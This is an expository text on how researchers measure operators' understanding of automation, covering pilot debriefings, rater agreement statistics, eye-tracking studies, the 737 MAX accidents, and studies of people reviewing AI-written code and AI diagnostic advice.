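Researchers can detect false memories of cues by comparing each cue the pilot mentions with the recording of the displays. They should let the pilot name the cues first, because asking about a specific indication could lead the pilot to remember one that never appeared.

Some self-reports in that experiment did match the pilots' behavior. The researchers' attempt to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This analysis was post hoc, and if the pilots described their attitude after flying, those who had just checked carefully might have been more inclined to call themselves accountable.

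Some researchers use a rating scale, which takes much less time than an interview. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, used the Situation Awareness Rating Technique in an experiment for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. One pilot flew an Airbus A350 simulator alone in cruise while the other rested. With this technique, people rate their understanding of the situation, the demands on their attention, and the attention they had available. Such ratings can show whether pilots felt they were losing track, but a pilot who misunderstands a mode without knowing it can still rate his understanding highly.

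### From answers to a score

To compare groups of pilots, researchers have to sort the interviews into categories, and they should write the rules for doing so before reading any answers. For the runway change, "understood" might mean that the pilot said, before the sixth question, that changing the runway had deleted the restriction. "Partly understood" could cover pilots who noticed that the restriction was missing but gave a wrong reason or none. The rules also have to cover pilots who give two explanations or change their minds during the replay.

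At least two judges who know the automation should then apply the rules separately, without knowing whether the aircraft met the restriction. A judge who knows that a pilot succeeded may score a vague answer generously, and the interview scores would then match the success rate partly because the judge knew the result. Complete blinding is difficult because pilots tend to mention the outcome. Someone else can remove those remarks from the transcripts, but should keep any that the judges need to follow the explanation.

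The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pilots whom both judges put in the same category. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which researchers often allow for with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each decide whether 50 pilots understood an event. They agree that 20 did and 20 did not, and disagree about the other 10, so their agreement is 80 per cent. One judge decides that 24 pilots understood and the other decides that 26 did. Judges who assigned the labels at random in these proportions would agree on about 50 per cent of the pilots. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

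If each judge instead credits only five of the 50 pilots with understanding the event, and the two choose entirely different pilots, they still agree on 40 of the 50, or 80 per cent, because both reject the same 40. But chance agreement is now 82 per cent, so kappa is about −0.11. The simple percentage would hide the fact that the judges did not agree on a single pilot who understood the event.

Judges can also agree and both be wrong, for instance because they are impressed by the same confident use of technical terms. Researchers therefore need to know two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of pilots with real understanding whom the judges classify as having understood. Specificity is the share of pilots without it whom the judges classify as not having understood. If u is again the true share of pilots who understand, the share that the judges report is:

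reported share = u × sensitivity + (1 − u) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the judges report that 48 per cent of pilots understood, with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent. Solving for u gives:

u = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.48 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.70 = 0.40

So the true share is 40 per cent. Of every 100 pilots, 40 understand the event, and the judges credit 36 of them with understanding it. The judges also credit 12 of the 60 who do not understand it, so a quarter of the pilots they credit are credited wrongly. The correction improves the estimate for the group, but it cannot identify which pilots were misjudged.

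This is the formula for success rates, with sensitivity in place of the success rate with understanding and one minus specificity in place of the success rate without it. Sensitivity and one minus specificity are 70 points apart here, so an error of 10 points in the reported share shifts the estimate of u by about 14 points.

Small samples still leave a wide range of plausible values. If the 48 per cent came from 12 of 25 pilots, Wilson's method gives an interval of about 30 to 67 per cent for the reported share. Correcting for the judges' errors turns this into an interval of 14 to 66 per cent for u, even if the researchers know the error rates exactly.

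They usually have to estimate those rates too. They can debrief people whose knowledge they have established separately, such as instructors who teach the runway rule and pilots who have never learned it, then mix the transcripts and see how the judges classify them. If the judges correctly reject 16 of 20 untaught pilots, the estimated specificity is 80 per cent, but its interval runs from about 58 to 92 per cent. From that uncertainty alone, u could be anywhere from about 13 to 49 per cent. The test may also overstate the judges' accuracy, since instructors and untaught pilots are easier to tell apart than ordinary pilots who half remember the rule.

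The correction sometimes gives an impossible answer. If the judges credited only 15 per cent of pilots, the formula would put the true share at about −7 per cent, because with a specificity of 80 per cent they should credit about 20 per cent even if no pilot understood. A negative result can arise by chance in a small sample, but in a large one it means the assumed specificity is too low for these pilots.

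The judges' error rates may also differ between the groups being compared. Experienced pilots use cockpit terminology fluently, so judges may be more likely to credit them with understanding they don't have. Suppose that 40 per cent of both experienced pilots and trainees understand an event, and that sensitivity is 90 per cent for both groups. If specificity is 70 per cent for the experienced pilots and 90 per cent for the trainees, the judges will credit 54 per cent of the experienced pilots and 42 per cent of the trainees with understanding. Experience would then seem to improve understanding by 12 percentage points when it had made no difference, unless the researchers estimated specificity separately for each group.

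## What eye tracking adds

An eye tracker records where pilots look throughout the flight. It doesn't prompt them like a probe question or rely on their memory like a debriefing. But a pilot can look straight at an indication without understanding or even noticing it.

### What a gaze record contains

The tracker may be fixed in the cockpit or worn as a pair of glasses. Sarter (2024) defines the basic terms in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a University of Michigan report for the Federal Aviation Administration. A fixation is a period when the gaze stays nearly still and the person takes in visual information. Between fixations the eyes make rapid jumps, called saccades, during which the brain suppresses vision. Researchers divide the cockpit into areas of interest, such as a whole display or just the mode annunciations, and call each unbroken visit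 to an area a dwell.

The most common measure is percentage dwell time, the share of looking time that a pilot gives to each area. It doesn't show when or how often the pilot looked there. Suppose two pilots each spend six seconds of a minute on the mode annunciations. One glances at them for a second every ten seconds, while the other studies them for the first six seconds and doesn't look at them again. Both score 10 per cent, but if the mode changes halfway through the minute, only the first pilot can have read the new label.

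Researchers can separate the two by checking whether a pilot looked at the annunciation after it changed, or by measuring how long the pilot went without looking at it. They can also use entropy to measure how unpredictable the order of the dwells is. If a pilot always moves from the attitude indicator to the airspeed, that step has an entropy of zero, but if any of four instruments is equally likely to come next, its entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

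Applied to the Boeing 747-400 that changes to VNAV ALT during cruise, the chain that Mumaw and Billman describe requires the pilot to:

1. look at the annunciation
2. notice that it reads "VNAV ALT" and not "VNAV PTH"
3. know that VNAV ALT holds the altitude
4. predict that the aircraft will therefore stay level when its descent is due
5. change the mode

An eye tracker records only the first step.

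### The descent that did not begin

The 747-400 experiment that Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published in 2007 recorded what pilots did and where they looked, then tested their mental models after the flight. In 2000, when data collection had just finished, Mumaw described the aim as finding out whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan the displays poorly or because they don't know what to expect of the automation.

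Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines each flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The full-mission simulator did not move, and an experimenter sat in the second seat. The planted events included a runway change that deleted the takeoff speeds, instructions that took the aircraft off its programmed route, and the loss of the glideslope during the approach.

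Pilots spent 31 per cent of the time looking at the primary flight display, which shows attitude, speed and altitude, and 25 per cent looking at the navigation display. They spent only 2.5 per cent looking at the mode annunciations. Their glances at the annunciations averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for other parts of the primary flight display.

The wrong vertical mode appeared during cruise, when the pilot entered a revised cruising altitude in the FMS. This entry caused the automation to switch to VNAV ALT, and the pilot had to take an extra step to restore VNAV PTH.

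Of the 16 pilots who did not take that step in time, nine looked at the VNAV ALT annunciation but did not act on it, and the other seven apparently never looked at it. If the four successful pilots also looked, 13 pilots saw the annunciation and nine of them, about 69 per cent, failed to act. With so few pilots, the Wilson interval for that share is wide, roughly 42 to 87 per cent, but even at 42 per cent, looking would be a poor indicator of whether a pilot acted.

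The nine pilots may have failed for different reasons that would produce much the same gaze record. One might have been thinking about something else while his eyes rested on the label. Another might have read "VNAV", assumed the rest was as usual, and moved on. A third might have read the whole label without knowing what the mode does, and a fourth might have known but not thought ahead to the descent.

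The researchers' questions about Vertical Navigation help to separate these cases. For a pilot who did not correct the mode, the combinations suggest the following:

| | Can explain VNAV ALT afterwards | Cannot explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Looked at the annunciation** | Did not take in the label, or knew the rule but did not apply it | Probably did not understand the mode, and may not have taken in the label either |
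| **Did not look** | Probably missed the change | Missed the change, and might not have acted on it anyway |

The upper left cell still has two possible explanations, failure to notice and inert knowledge. As in a debriefing, a right answer is weaker evidence than a wrong one, because some pilots may have worked out the rule from what happened at the descent point.

The pilots' reactions also point to a lack of understanding. According to Mumaw and Billman, many pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why. A pilot who knew the mode but had overlooked the label should have been able to recognise the cause once the aircraft stayed level. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens concluded that both problems were present. Pilots often failed to check the modes they had selected or to notice automatic changes, and at other times looked at an annunciation without working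 out what it meant for the aircraft.

The experimenters also displayed three false annunciations, each showing a mode that would not normally appear at that point in the flight. Between 10 and 12 pilots looked at each one, but only one pilot noticed that one was inappropriate, and only once. These results are weaker evidence of misunderstanding than the VNAV ALT event because the false annunciations had no effect on the aircraft. A pilot could have found one odd, seen that the flight was proceeding normally and said nothing.

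### When eyes and attention separate

Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why a fixation may not mean that a pilot noticed anything. One is that pilots' minds sometimes wander to a holiday or a family problem while they look at their instruments. Pilots seem able to suppress such thoughts when they expect a short, important period of monitoring, so a busy hour in a simulator may contain less mind-wandering than a long, quiet cruise.

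Attention can also shift to sound. A pilot working out a complicated clearance change over the radio may keep looking at the altimeter without taking in the altitude.

People can miss things in plain view because of what they expect to see, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half the people following one part of the action in a video failed to notice something unexpected in the same place, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through. Mumaw and Billman compare this with the Spanair 5022 accident, in which a visual check of the flaps before takeoff did not reveal that they were set wrong.

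Something similar may happen with mode annunciations. Sarter describes an experiment by Diez and colleagues, who interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots during simulated flights and asked what the instruments had been displaying. The pilots remembered altitude and airspeed well. They could say whether some mode was engaged, but often not which one, especially for Vertical Navigation (VNAV). So a pilot could look at "VNAV ALT" and remember only "VNAV".

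The opposite error occurs when pilots notice something without looking directly at it. Mumaw and Billman point out that peripheral vision can pick up a fast-moving speed or altitude scale, or the other pilot's larger movements. One pilot in Sarter's focus groups rests his hands on the moving thrust levers during an approach, and said he notices vertical deviations by touch almost before he sees them on the instruments. Peripheral vision is much less useful for reading a few small letters, so failing to look at a mode annunciation is stronger evidence that a pilot missed it than failing to look at a moving altitude scale.

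The length of a glance doesn't reliably distinguish seeing from understanding, because a long look can also be a sign of confusion. Diez and colleagues found a trend for pilots to look 200 to 300 milliseconds longer at indications they later remembered. But in another simulator study, looks of more than eight seconds at the annunciations were rare and occurred when pilots seemed unsure what the label meant.

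Entropy is just as ambiguous. In one experiment, it rose when crews were searching for a fault they knew existed. In another, it was higher among pilots who felt threatened by an engine failure, and the disrupted scanning was associated with poorer flying. A researcher with only the gaze record could not tell an active search from a loss of control over attention.

### What successful pilots looked at

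Despite these limits, gaze data can be useful. A NASA study by Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues (2021), *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, gives some of the best evidence that where pilots look matters. Nineteen first officers monitored flights in a Boeing 737-700 simulator beside a confederate captain who made scripted errors. They flew two scenarios, trained in monitoring for an hour, and flew two more. Zaal and colleagues analysed gaze in four of the 15 challenges for the 17 pilots whom the equipment tracked well enough.

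In two challenges, the aircraft risked missing a speed or altitude restriction. In one, a controller assigned a lower speed than planned at the start of the descent, which made the next altitude restriction almost impossible to meet. Pilots succeeded if they noticed the problem and mentioned it. The other two challenges concerned the flaps. In one, the captain asked for a setting with a limit of 170 knots while the aircraft was still at about 190, and the pilot had to wait for it to slow.

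Successful pilots seemed to look more at the display that mattered most to the problem. In the almost impossible descent, this was the navigation display, which included a side view of the flight path. For the flap problem, it was the primary flight display, which shows airspeed. Unsuccessful pilots divided their gaze between the two displays similarly whatever the problem. The result fits the view in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) that monitoring is "sense-making, not scanning". On this view, pilots know where to look because they have some idea of what could go wrong.

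The evidence is tentative, however. Zaal and colleagues explored these differences without testing them statistically, and only a few pilots failed some of the challenges. They also did not calibrate the tracker for each pilot, so they could tell which display a pilot was looking at but not which part of it. Glances at the airspeed and at the mode annunciations would both have counted as looks at the primary flight display.

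The recording of the early flap request ended when the pilot moved the flap lever. Pilots who obeyed the captain immediately therefore left only a moment of gaze data, while those who waited had time to watch the airspeed fall. Some of the difference in gaze may result from the decision to wait rather than cause it. The same could be true of the restrictions, since a pilot who already suspects the aircraft will be too high has a reason to study the side view.

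Gaze data can also correct experts' beliefs about how pilots monitor. During the final approach, monitoring pilots spent 41 per cent of the time looking at the primary flight display with the flight director on and 49 per cent with it off. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was in the opposite direction to what several of the airline's instructors expected, as they thought the flight director drew a monitoring pilot's eyes to that display.

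Without eye tracking, it would be almost impossible to count the mode changes that pilots never look at. Sarter reports an experiment in which 12 pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a simulator and never looked at the annunciation for about 40 per cent of 418 mode changes. Some pilots had selected the new mode themselves and may have known what it was, but they had not checked that the automation had accepted it.

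There is also some evidence that changing pilots' scanning can improve their flying. In another experiment that Sarter describes, seven airline pilots received feedback on their scanning and saw recordings of very accurate pilots' eye movements. Their monitoring and their flying on a manual approach improved compared with a control group of seven. The groups were tiny, and a manual approach doesn't test whether pilots understand the automation.

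Gaze seems to be a good guide to what job a person is doing. *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers in Munich and Zurich could distinguish the flying pilot from the monitoring pilot by gaze alone. But a pilot can scan like a monitoring pilot without understanding what he sees.

Sarter considers eye tracking promising but finds no agreed standard for good scanning. One airline she interviewed hoped to derive rules such as looking at the airspeed four to seven times during the final approach. The NASA results are a reason for caution about fixed rules, because the successful pilots seemed to change where they looked to suit the problem. Sarter recommends combining gaze data with records of what pilots do and say. Mumaw and Billman give similar advice, but the agreement is not fully independent. Sarter and Mumaw both worked on the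 747 experiment, and Mumaw and Billman both worked on the NASA study.

### What a missing glance can rule out

Suppose a pilot meets the 12,000-foot restriction and says in the debriefing that he checked the mode before starting down. If eye tracking shows that he did not look at the mode annunciation before the descent, he did not check the mode there. This conclusion requires a recording without gaps and a tracker accurate enough to distinguish looks at the annunciation from looks at its surroundings. Zaal and colleagues excluded two pilots, one of whom wore glasses, which can reflect light and disrupt the tracking.

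If a perfect eye-tracking recording shows no glance at the mode display, the researcher can conclude that the pilot didn't check it. If the pilot had no other way to learn of a mode change, the researcher can also conclude that he didn't know about the change. But the pilot might still have known the mode, because he could have selected it himself a minute earlier and remembered it.

In the 747 experiment, a failure to look at the label can explain at most seven of the 16 failures to restore VNAV PTH. The other nine pilots looked at it and did nothing, and some of the seven might have done the same if they had looked. To find out whether a pilot who looked at "VNAV ALT" also understood it, a researcher still has to ask the pilot what the aircraft will do at the descent point, or wait to see whether the pilot changes the mode.

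## Tests of explanation, and how much understanding pilots need

Researchers can also test what pilots know about the automation without using a simulator. Mauro and colleagues gave each of their 202 airline pilots written descriptions of three events, drawn from a set of five, in which the automation worked properly but surprised the crew.

The easiest event to explain concerned the localizer, the radio beam that lines an aircraft up with the runway. A controller orders a sharp turn towards the beam. The pilot enters the heading and arms the localizer mode, but the aircraft flies through the beam and tries to capture it from the other side. A pilot flying by hand would also overshoot after approaching the beam too fast, too close to the transmitter and at too large an angle. Pilots could therefore work out the explanation from ordinary flying.

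In the hardest event, the pilot programs the descent correctly and engages the FMS, but the aircraft misses its crossing restrictions. Whether it can meet them depends on its distance from the crossing point, altitude and speed over the ground. The computer does not show its calculations and does not always warn the crew that the aircraft will miss a restriction.

Mauro and colleagues scored an explanation as "complete" if it described how the conditions caused the automation's behavior, and "correct" if it gave an accurate cause without that link. They gave no credit for a remedy without a cause and scored blank answers as wrong. The main results combine complete and correct explanations, so a pilot could score well by naming causes without knowing how the automation had responded to them.

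| Event | All of the pilot's explanations acceptable | At least one acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flies through the localizer | 83% | 91% |
| Aircraft climbs past a newly entered altitude | 49% | 58% |
| Aircraft does not turn after takeoff | 48% | 68% |
| Aircraft does not join the approach after a runway change | 29% | 42% |
| Aircraft misses its crossing restrictions | 21% | 39% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 19 to 86 per cent, but those figures are numbers of pilots in the results table. The percentages run from 21 to 83. The more generous standard in the right-hand column is worth considering because the questionnaire asked for as many explanations as possible, and the middle column excludes pilots who added a bad guess to a good answer.

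Flight experience, experience with automation and the source of a pilot's training did not predict performance. Captains averaged about 10,900 flight hours, compared with 2,400 for first officers, and rated the FMS as more understandable, but they explained the events no better. Pilots who considered the FMS more predictable did give better explanations, and those who considered it more complex gave better explanations of the missed restrictions. Perhaps pilots who know the rules find a complicated system predictable, but the study can't show whether the knowledge or the perception came first.

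### What a written test can measure

A questionnaire can reach many more pilots than a simulator study. Mauro and colleagues had 178 usable questionnaires, and 89 of those pilots answered the question about the missed restrictions. Of those 89, 21 per cent gave only acceptable explanations. The 95 per cent interval by Wilson's method is about 14 to 31 per cent, roughly half as wide as it would be for a similar result from the 20 pilots in the Sarter and Woods experiment. In a written test, researchers also ask directly for the explanation, which a pilot in a simulator may never need to give.

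However, the questionnaire told pilots that something had gone wrong and which buttons the crew had pressed. In flight, they would have had to notice the problem themselves, often while busy, and then respond. In other ways the test may have been harder than flying, because pilots had no displays to consult and the events did not always apply to their own aircraft. The researchers excluded 24 questionnaires with too much unclear or incomplete data. If the pilots who completed them understood less than the others, the results are too favourable.

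A pilot who explains the automation poorly may still be competent. For example, a pilot who has often ended up too high with a tailwind may start descending early and watch the altitude closely, yet be unable to say how the computer calculates the descent path. Whether that is good enough depends on how much pilots need to understand.

### How simple can a pilot's model be?

Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999) argue in *Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* that pilots "should and do apparently develop and use simplified models" of the automation. Their reason is that the diagrams of its logic run to dozens of pages, largely because of rare conditions, and are probably too complex even for the engineers who drew them to understand easily.

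Their study surveyed attitudes, so it could not test whether those models were good enough. It found one worrying pattern among Boeing 757 and 767 pilots, and this pattern accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in their answers. Pilots who fit it tended to agree that automation helped them stay ahead of the airplane, but also that it surprised them and had modes they did not understand. Hutchins and colleagues call this "automation as magic", because the automation works but the pilot doesn't know why. Pilots with more experience of automated aircraft fit the pattern less closely. Experience did not predict better explanations in the questionnaire study, so pilots may become comfortable with the automation faster than they learn to explain it. However, the two studies used different pilots and measures.

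Hutchins (2007) followed pilots through their first 18 months on the Airbus A320 in *Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight*. The pilots relied on a few simple models, some of them physical, such as pulling the thrust back. They mastered the modes that follow targets on the panel before those that follow the computer's programmed path, and their models of the more complex programmed modes were still changing after 18 months. Hutchins inferred much of this from which terms the pilots used, and which they used together, in 336,000 words of interviews. These patterns are reasonable evidence that the pilots' thinking was changing, but they don't show how well the pilots could predict what the aircraft would do. Only seven of the original 15 pilots gave the last interview.

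Mauro and colleagues argue that training pilots only in procedures leaves them open to surprise when conditions don't match the procedure. In its 2014 guide to monitoring, quoted in Air Facts' *On automation and airmanship* (2020), the Flight Safety Foundation also criticises training for emphasising "button pushing" over accurate mental models. The interrupted descent in the experiment by Pizziol and colleagues supports these criticisms, since most pilots who failed it apparently knew both of the rules involved.

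The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Hutchins also worked with an airline and Airbus to redesign training for the A320's programmed descent mode, in response to what a UC San Diego project summary describes as an apparently "critical need" for better understanding of the most complex modes. Mauro and colleagues want pilots to know what each mode controls, what data and targets it uses, and what happens when it reaches or misses those targets, but not the underlying engineering. This is also a simplified model, so the important question is which details a pilot can safely leave out.

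Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, offer a way to decide how much pilots need to understand. Their example is a vehicle whose driver uses a lever to choose between low, medium and high speeds. Within each speed, the gearbox shifts automatically between internal settings, eight in all. Pushing the lever up from low normally selects medium, but from one of the three internal settings in low it selects high.

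A driver whose model contains only low, medium and high cannot predict what the lever will do from low. The full model of eight settings would solve this problem, but so would a model of four that splits low into "low-1", where the next speed up is medium, and "low-2", where it is high. The display must also show whether low-1 or low-2 is active.

To check a simplified model, Heymann and Degani run it alongside the full model of the machine and look for two faults. The machine may be in a different mode from the one the user's model indicates, or it may make a change that the display shows but the user's model does not include. The result depends on the task, so the three-speed model is good enough for a driver who only needs to read the current speed off the display, but not for one who needs to know the next speed.

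The method finds gaps in the information users have been given, but not in what they remember or notice. It also works only if the description of the machine is right.

### What the 737 MAX pilots did not know

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had a new automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The pilots of the first aircraft, Lion Air flight 610, did not know that MCAS existed.

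Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, compare the machine model, which describes how the system works, with the user model, which is the pilot's mental model of the system. On the previous version of the 737, pilots could stop an unwanted stabilizer movement by moving the control column the other way, which triggered a switch under the cockpit floor. The same action worked on the MAX if the autopilot was pushing the nose down. But the designers intended MCAS to act while a pilot was pulling back, so they disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active.

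As in the gearbox, the same action could have two different results. No display showed which system was moving the stabilizer, so a pilot could not predict whether pulling back would stop it. In a later paper, Barshi, Degani and colleagues (2024) add that MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot corrected it, any number of times. If the pilot did not fully correct each activation, the stabilizer could eventually move so far that he was not strong enough to hold the nose up.

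On the Lion Air flight, a faulty sensor set off a stall warning at takeoff that shook the captain's control column. The sensor then caused MCAS to activate repeatedly. The captain countered 21 activations with a switch on the column and kept the aircraft flying. He never told the first officer what he was doing, and Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully conscious of it himself. The captain then handed over control, the first officer did not correct the stabilizer enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

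If someone had scored the captain just before the handover, he would have passed on both outcome and action. His corrections were skilled, but they gave the first officer no warning of what was coming. Even a nontechnical explanation, such as "The nose keeps going down, and I keep trimming it back up," would have told the first officer what to do.

The captain also did not know that MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted. The crew partly extended the flaps after the first activation but later raised them again. According to Barshi and colleagues, if the flaps had stayed out, MCAS would not have activated again and the flight could have landed safely.

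This omission alone does not explain the crash. The stall warning and other alerts had confused the crew before MCAS first activated. The crew of the second aircraft, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, supposedly knew about MCAS and had refreshed their training in how to disable it, but they crashed too. Design also limits what a test of pilots can show. Endsley told Congress that accidents often result from designs that don't account for human capabilities and limitations, and a pilot cannot predict behaviour that depends on something neither the training nor the displays reveal.

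### A standard for sufficient understanding

One standard that fits this evidence is that operators must be able, in the situations that matter, to predict what the automation will do, recognise when the prediction has failed, and intervene in time. Prediction alone is not enough because equipment can fail and no pilot understands the automation completely.

One pilot has a simplified model of the descent with the 12,000-foot restriction. He believes that "Level Change goes straight to the altitude in the window, whatever is in the computer." This leaves out how the automation controls thrust and pitch, but it correctly predicts that the aircraft will not stop at 12,000 feet if the window is set to 10,000. He can keep the window at 12,000 until the aircraft has passed the point. The model is safe for this task if he watches the altimeter to see whether the aircraft levels off.

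Another pilot believes, "Vertical Navigation meets the restrictions I programmed." This belief is correct on most flights, so he would probably have a high success rate. But it is wrong if the aircraft is too fast or too close to the waypoint to descend in time, or if a runway change has deleted the restriction. Because he is confident, he has little reason to check, and he may notice the problem too late to intervene.

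A better model would be "Vertical Navigation flies towards the restrictions still in the computer, but may miss them." That would give him reason to review the restrictions after a runway change and compare his altitude with the distance remaining. He does not need to learn how the computer calculates the path because, as with the gearbox, the model needs only the extra distinctions that change what the operator should expect or do.

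By this standard, pilots do not always have to explain why something happened. Pilots who are too high can often descend faster whatever the cause. They need to know more if different causes require different responses, if the automation will repeat the behaviour, or if a colleague has to take over. The 21 per cent who gave only acceptable explanations of the missed restrictions therefore does not indicate how many pilots could handle the problem, and the 83 per cent for the localizer does not show how many would notice an overshoot in time.

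Someone also has to decide which situations matter. A researcher could start with the manuals, but a test based only on the original 737 MAX manuals would have left out MCAS.

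## Evaluating people who oversee AI systems

People who oversee AI systems can also reach the right result without understanding it. A doctor may have to accept or reject an AI system's diagnosis, and a programmer may have to approve the work of an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. As in the cockpit, the automation produces most of the successes. If the diagnostic system is right 90 per cent of the time, a doctor who accepts every answer unread will also be right 90 per cent of the time.

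### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote a function, which participants could read, edit, run on their own examples or ask the agent about. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before participants could hand it over. The researchers told them in advance that these checks covered only basic functionality.

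The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. In one of these, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could rerun the supplied example, or ask the agent to check its work, without discovering the defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero.

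Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39 per cent. The agent's code had already passed the automatic checks in all 71. In 34 of the 43 attempts where participants left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each attempt got:

| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
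|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed it in another way | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more than the automatic checks required. If a process measure had recorded only whether they checked, 92 per cent of the attempts would therefore have passed. Most of the failures came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. In five attempts, participants missed evidence that was in front of them, much like the 747 pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing.

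As in the cockpit, eye tracking was not decisive. General measures, such as how often participants' eyes moved, did not reliably distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. Time spent distinguished them better. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though part of that difference may be the time it takes to make a repair.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent. They were no more likely to make extra checks, so their checks were apparently better targeted. One participant said they had inferred from the results that "there might be a trap in the questions". The first three tasks are therefore a better guide to how people review code when nobody has warned them, though practice may also explain some of the improvement.

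The overall figure of 39 per cent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the easiest defect in 75 per cent of attempts and the hardest in 8 per cent. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, but these groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

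### Doctors before and after advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After answering alone, they saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and passages from the medical texts it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. The invitation did not mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

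The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The reported counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying all of its answers. A researcher who ranked physicians by final accuracy could easily put one who copied CORA without reading the question above one who considered it carefully.

Measures of appropriate reliance avoid this problem by comparing a person's decisions before and after advice. Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of it and found that ten used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Chanda and colleagues used the same pair:

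relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to CORA's correct one / all wrong first answers for which CORA was correct = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / all correct first answers for which CORA was wrong = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

A physician who always copied CORA would score 100 per cent on the first measure and zero on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. The actual physicians changed a wrong answer in 64 per cent of cases when CORA was right and kept a correct answer in 65 per cent when CORA was wrong, so they did more than defer to it.

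However, the two measures cover only 219 of the 736 decisions. In the other 517, the physician and CORA were initially both right or both wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision matches the advice. A physician who agrees with CORA from the start may have checked its answer thoroughly or not at all.

The measures also do not show why a physician changed or kept an answer. One physician may switch because a cited passage shows where she went wrong, and another because she assumes the computer is probably right. If CORA is right, both improve their relative AI reliance. A physician who keeps a correct answer may have found the flaw in CORA's, or may just dislike changing her mind.

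The ratings of the cited passages bring us somewhat closer to the reasons:

| Physician's view of the citations | Changed a wrong answer when CORA was right | Gave up a correct answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When a citation seemed supportive, physicians accepted wrong advice nearly as often as correct advice. No passage could establish a wrong answer, so they were presumably satisfied with one that was merely on topic. The overall self-reliance rate of 65 per cent therefore averages two very different situations.

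The ratings are not a complete explanation either. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have rated them generously. The figure of 15 out of 23 is also imprecise. Chanda and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 17 to 53 per cent for the share who resisted wrong advice that seemed well supported. Having to rate every passage may also have made physicians read the sources more carefully than they would in a busy clinic.

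The evidence that faulty advice itself does harm is stronger. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Visual explanations of the advice did not eliminate the effect.

Measures of appropriate reliance also have a practical limit, because researchers need to know what people would have decided on their own. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that they do. This is reasonable for a doctor, who can make a diagnosis before seeing the computer's. But a person who approves an agent's actions usually sees only the action the agent proposes. Asking that person to plan each action first would change the job and remove most of the reason for using an agent.

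### What people can do without the assistant

Reviewers who cannot do the work themselves may struggle to notice when an AI system does it badly. Researchers can test this by taking the system away and seeing what the reviewers still know.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups and gave both groups two tasks using a Python library new to all of them. One group had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and explaining the library's main concepts, all skills they would need to supervise AI-written code.

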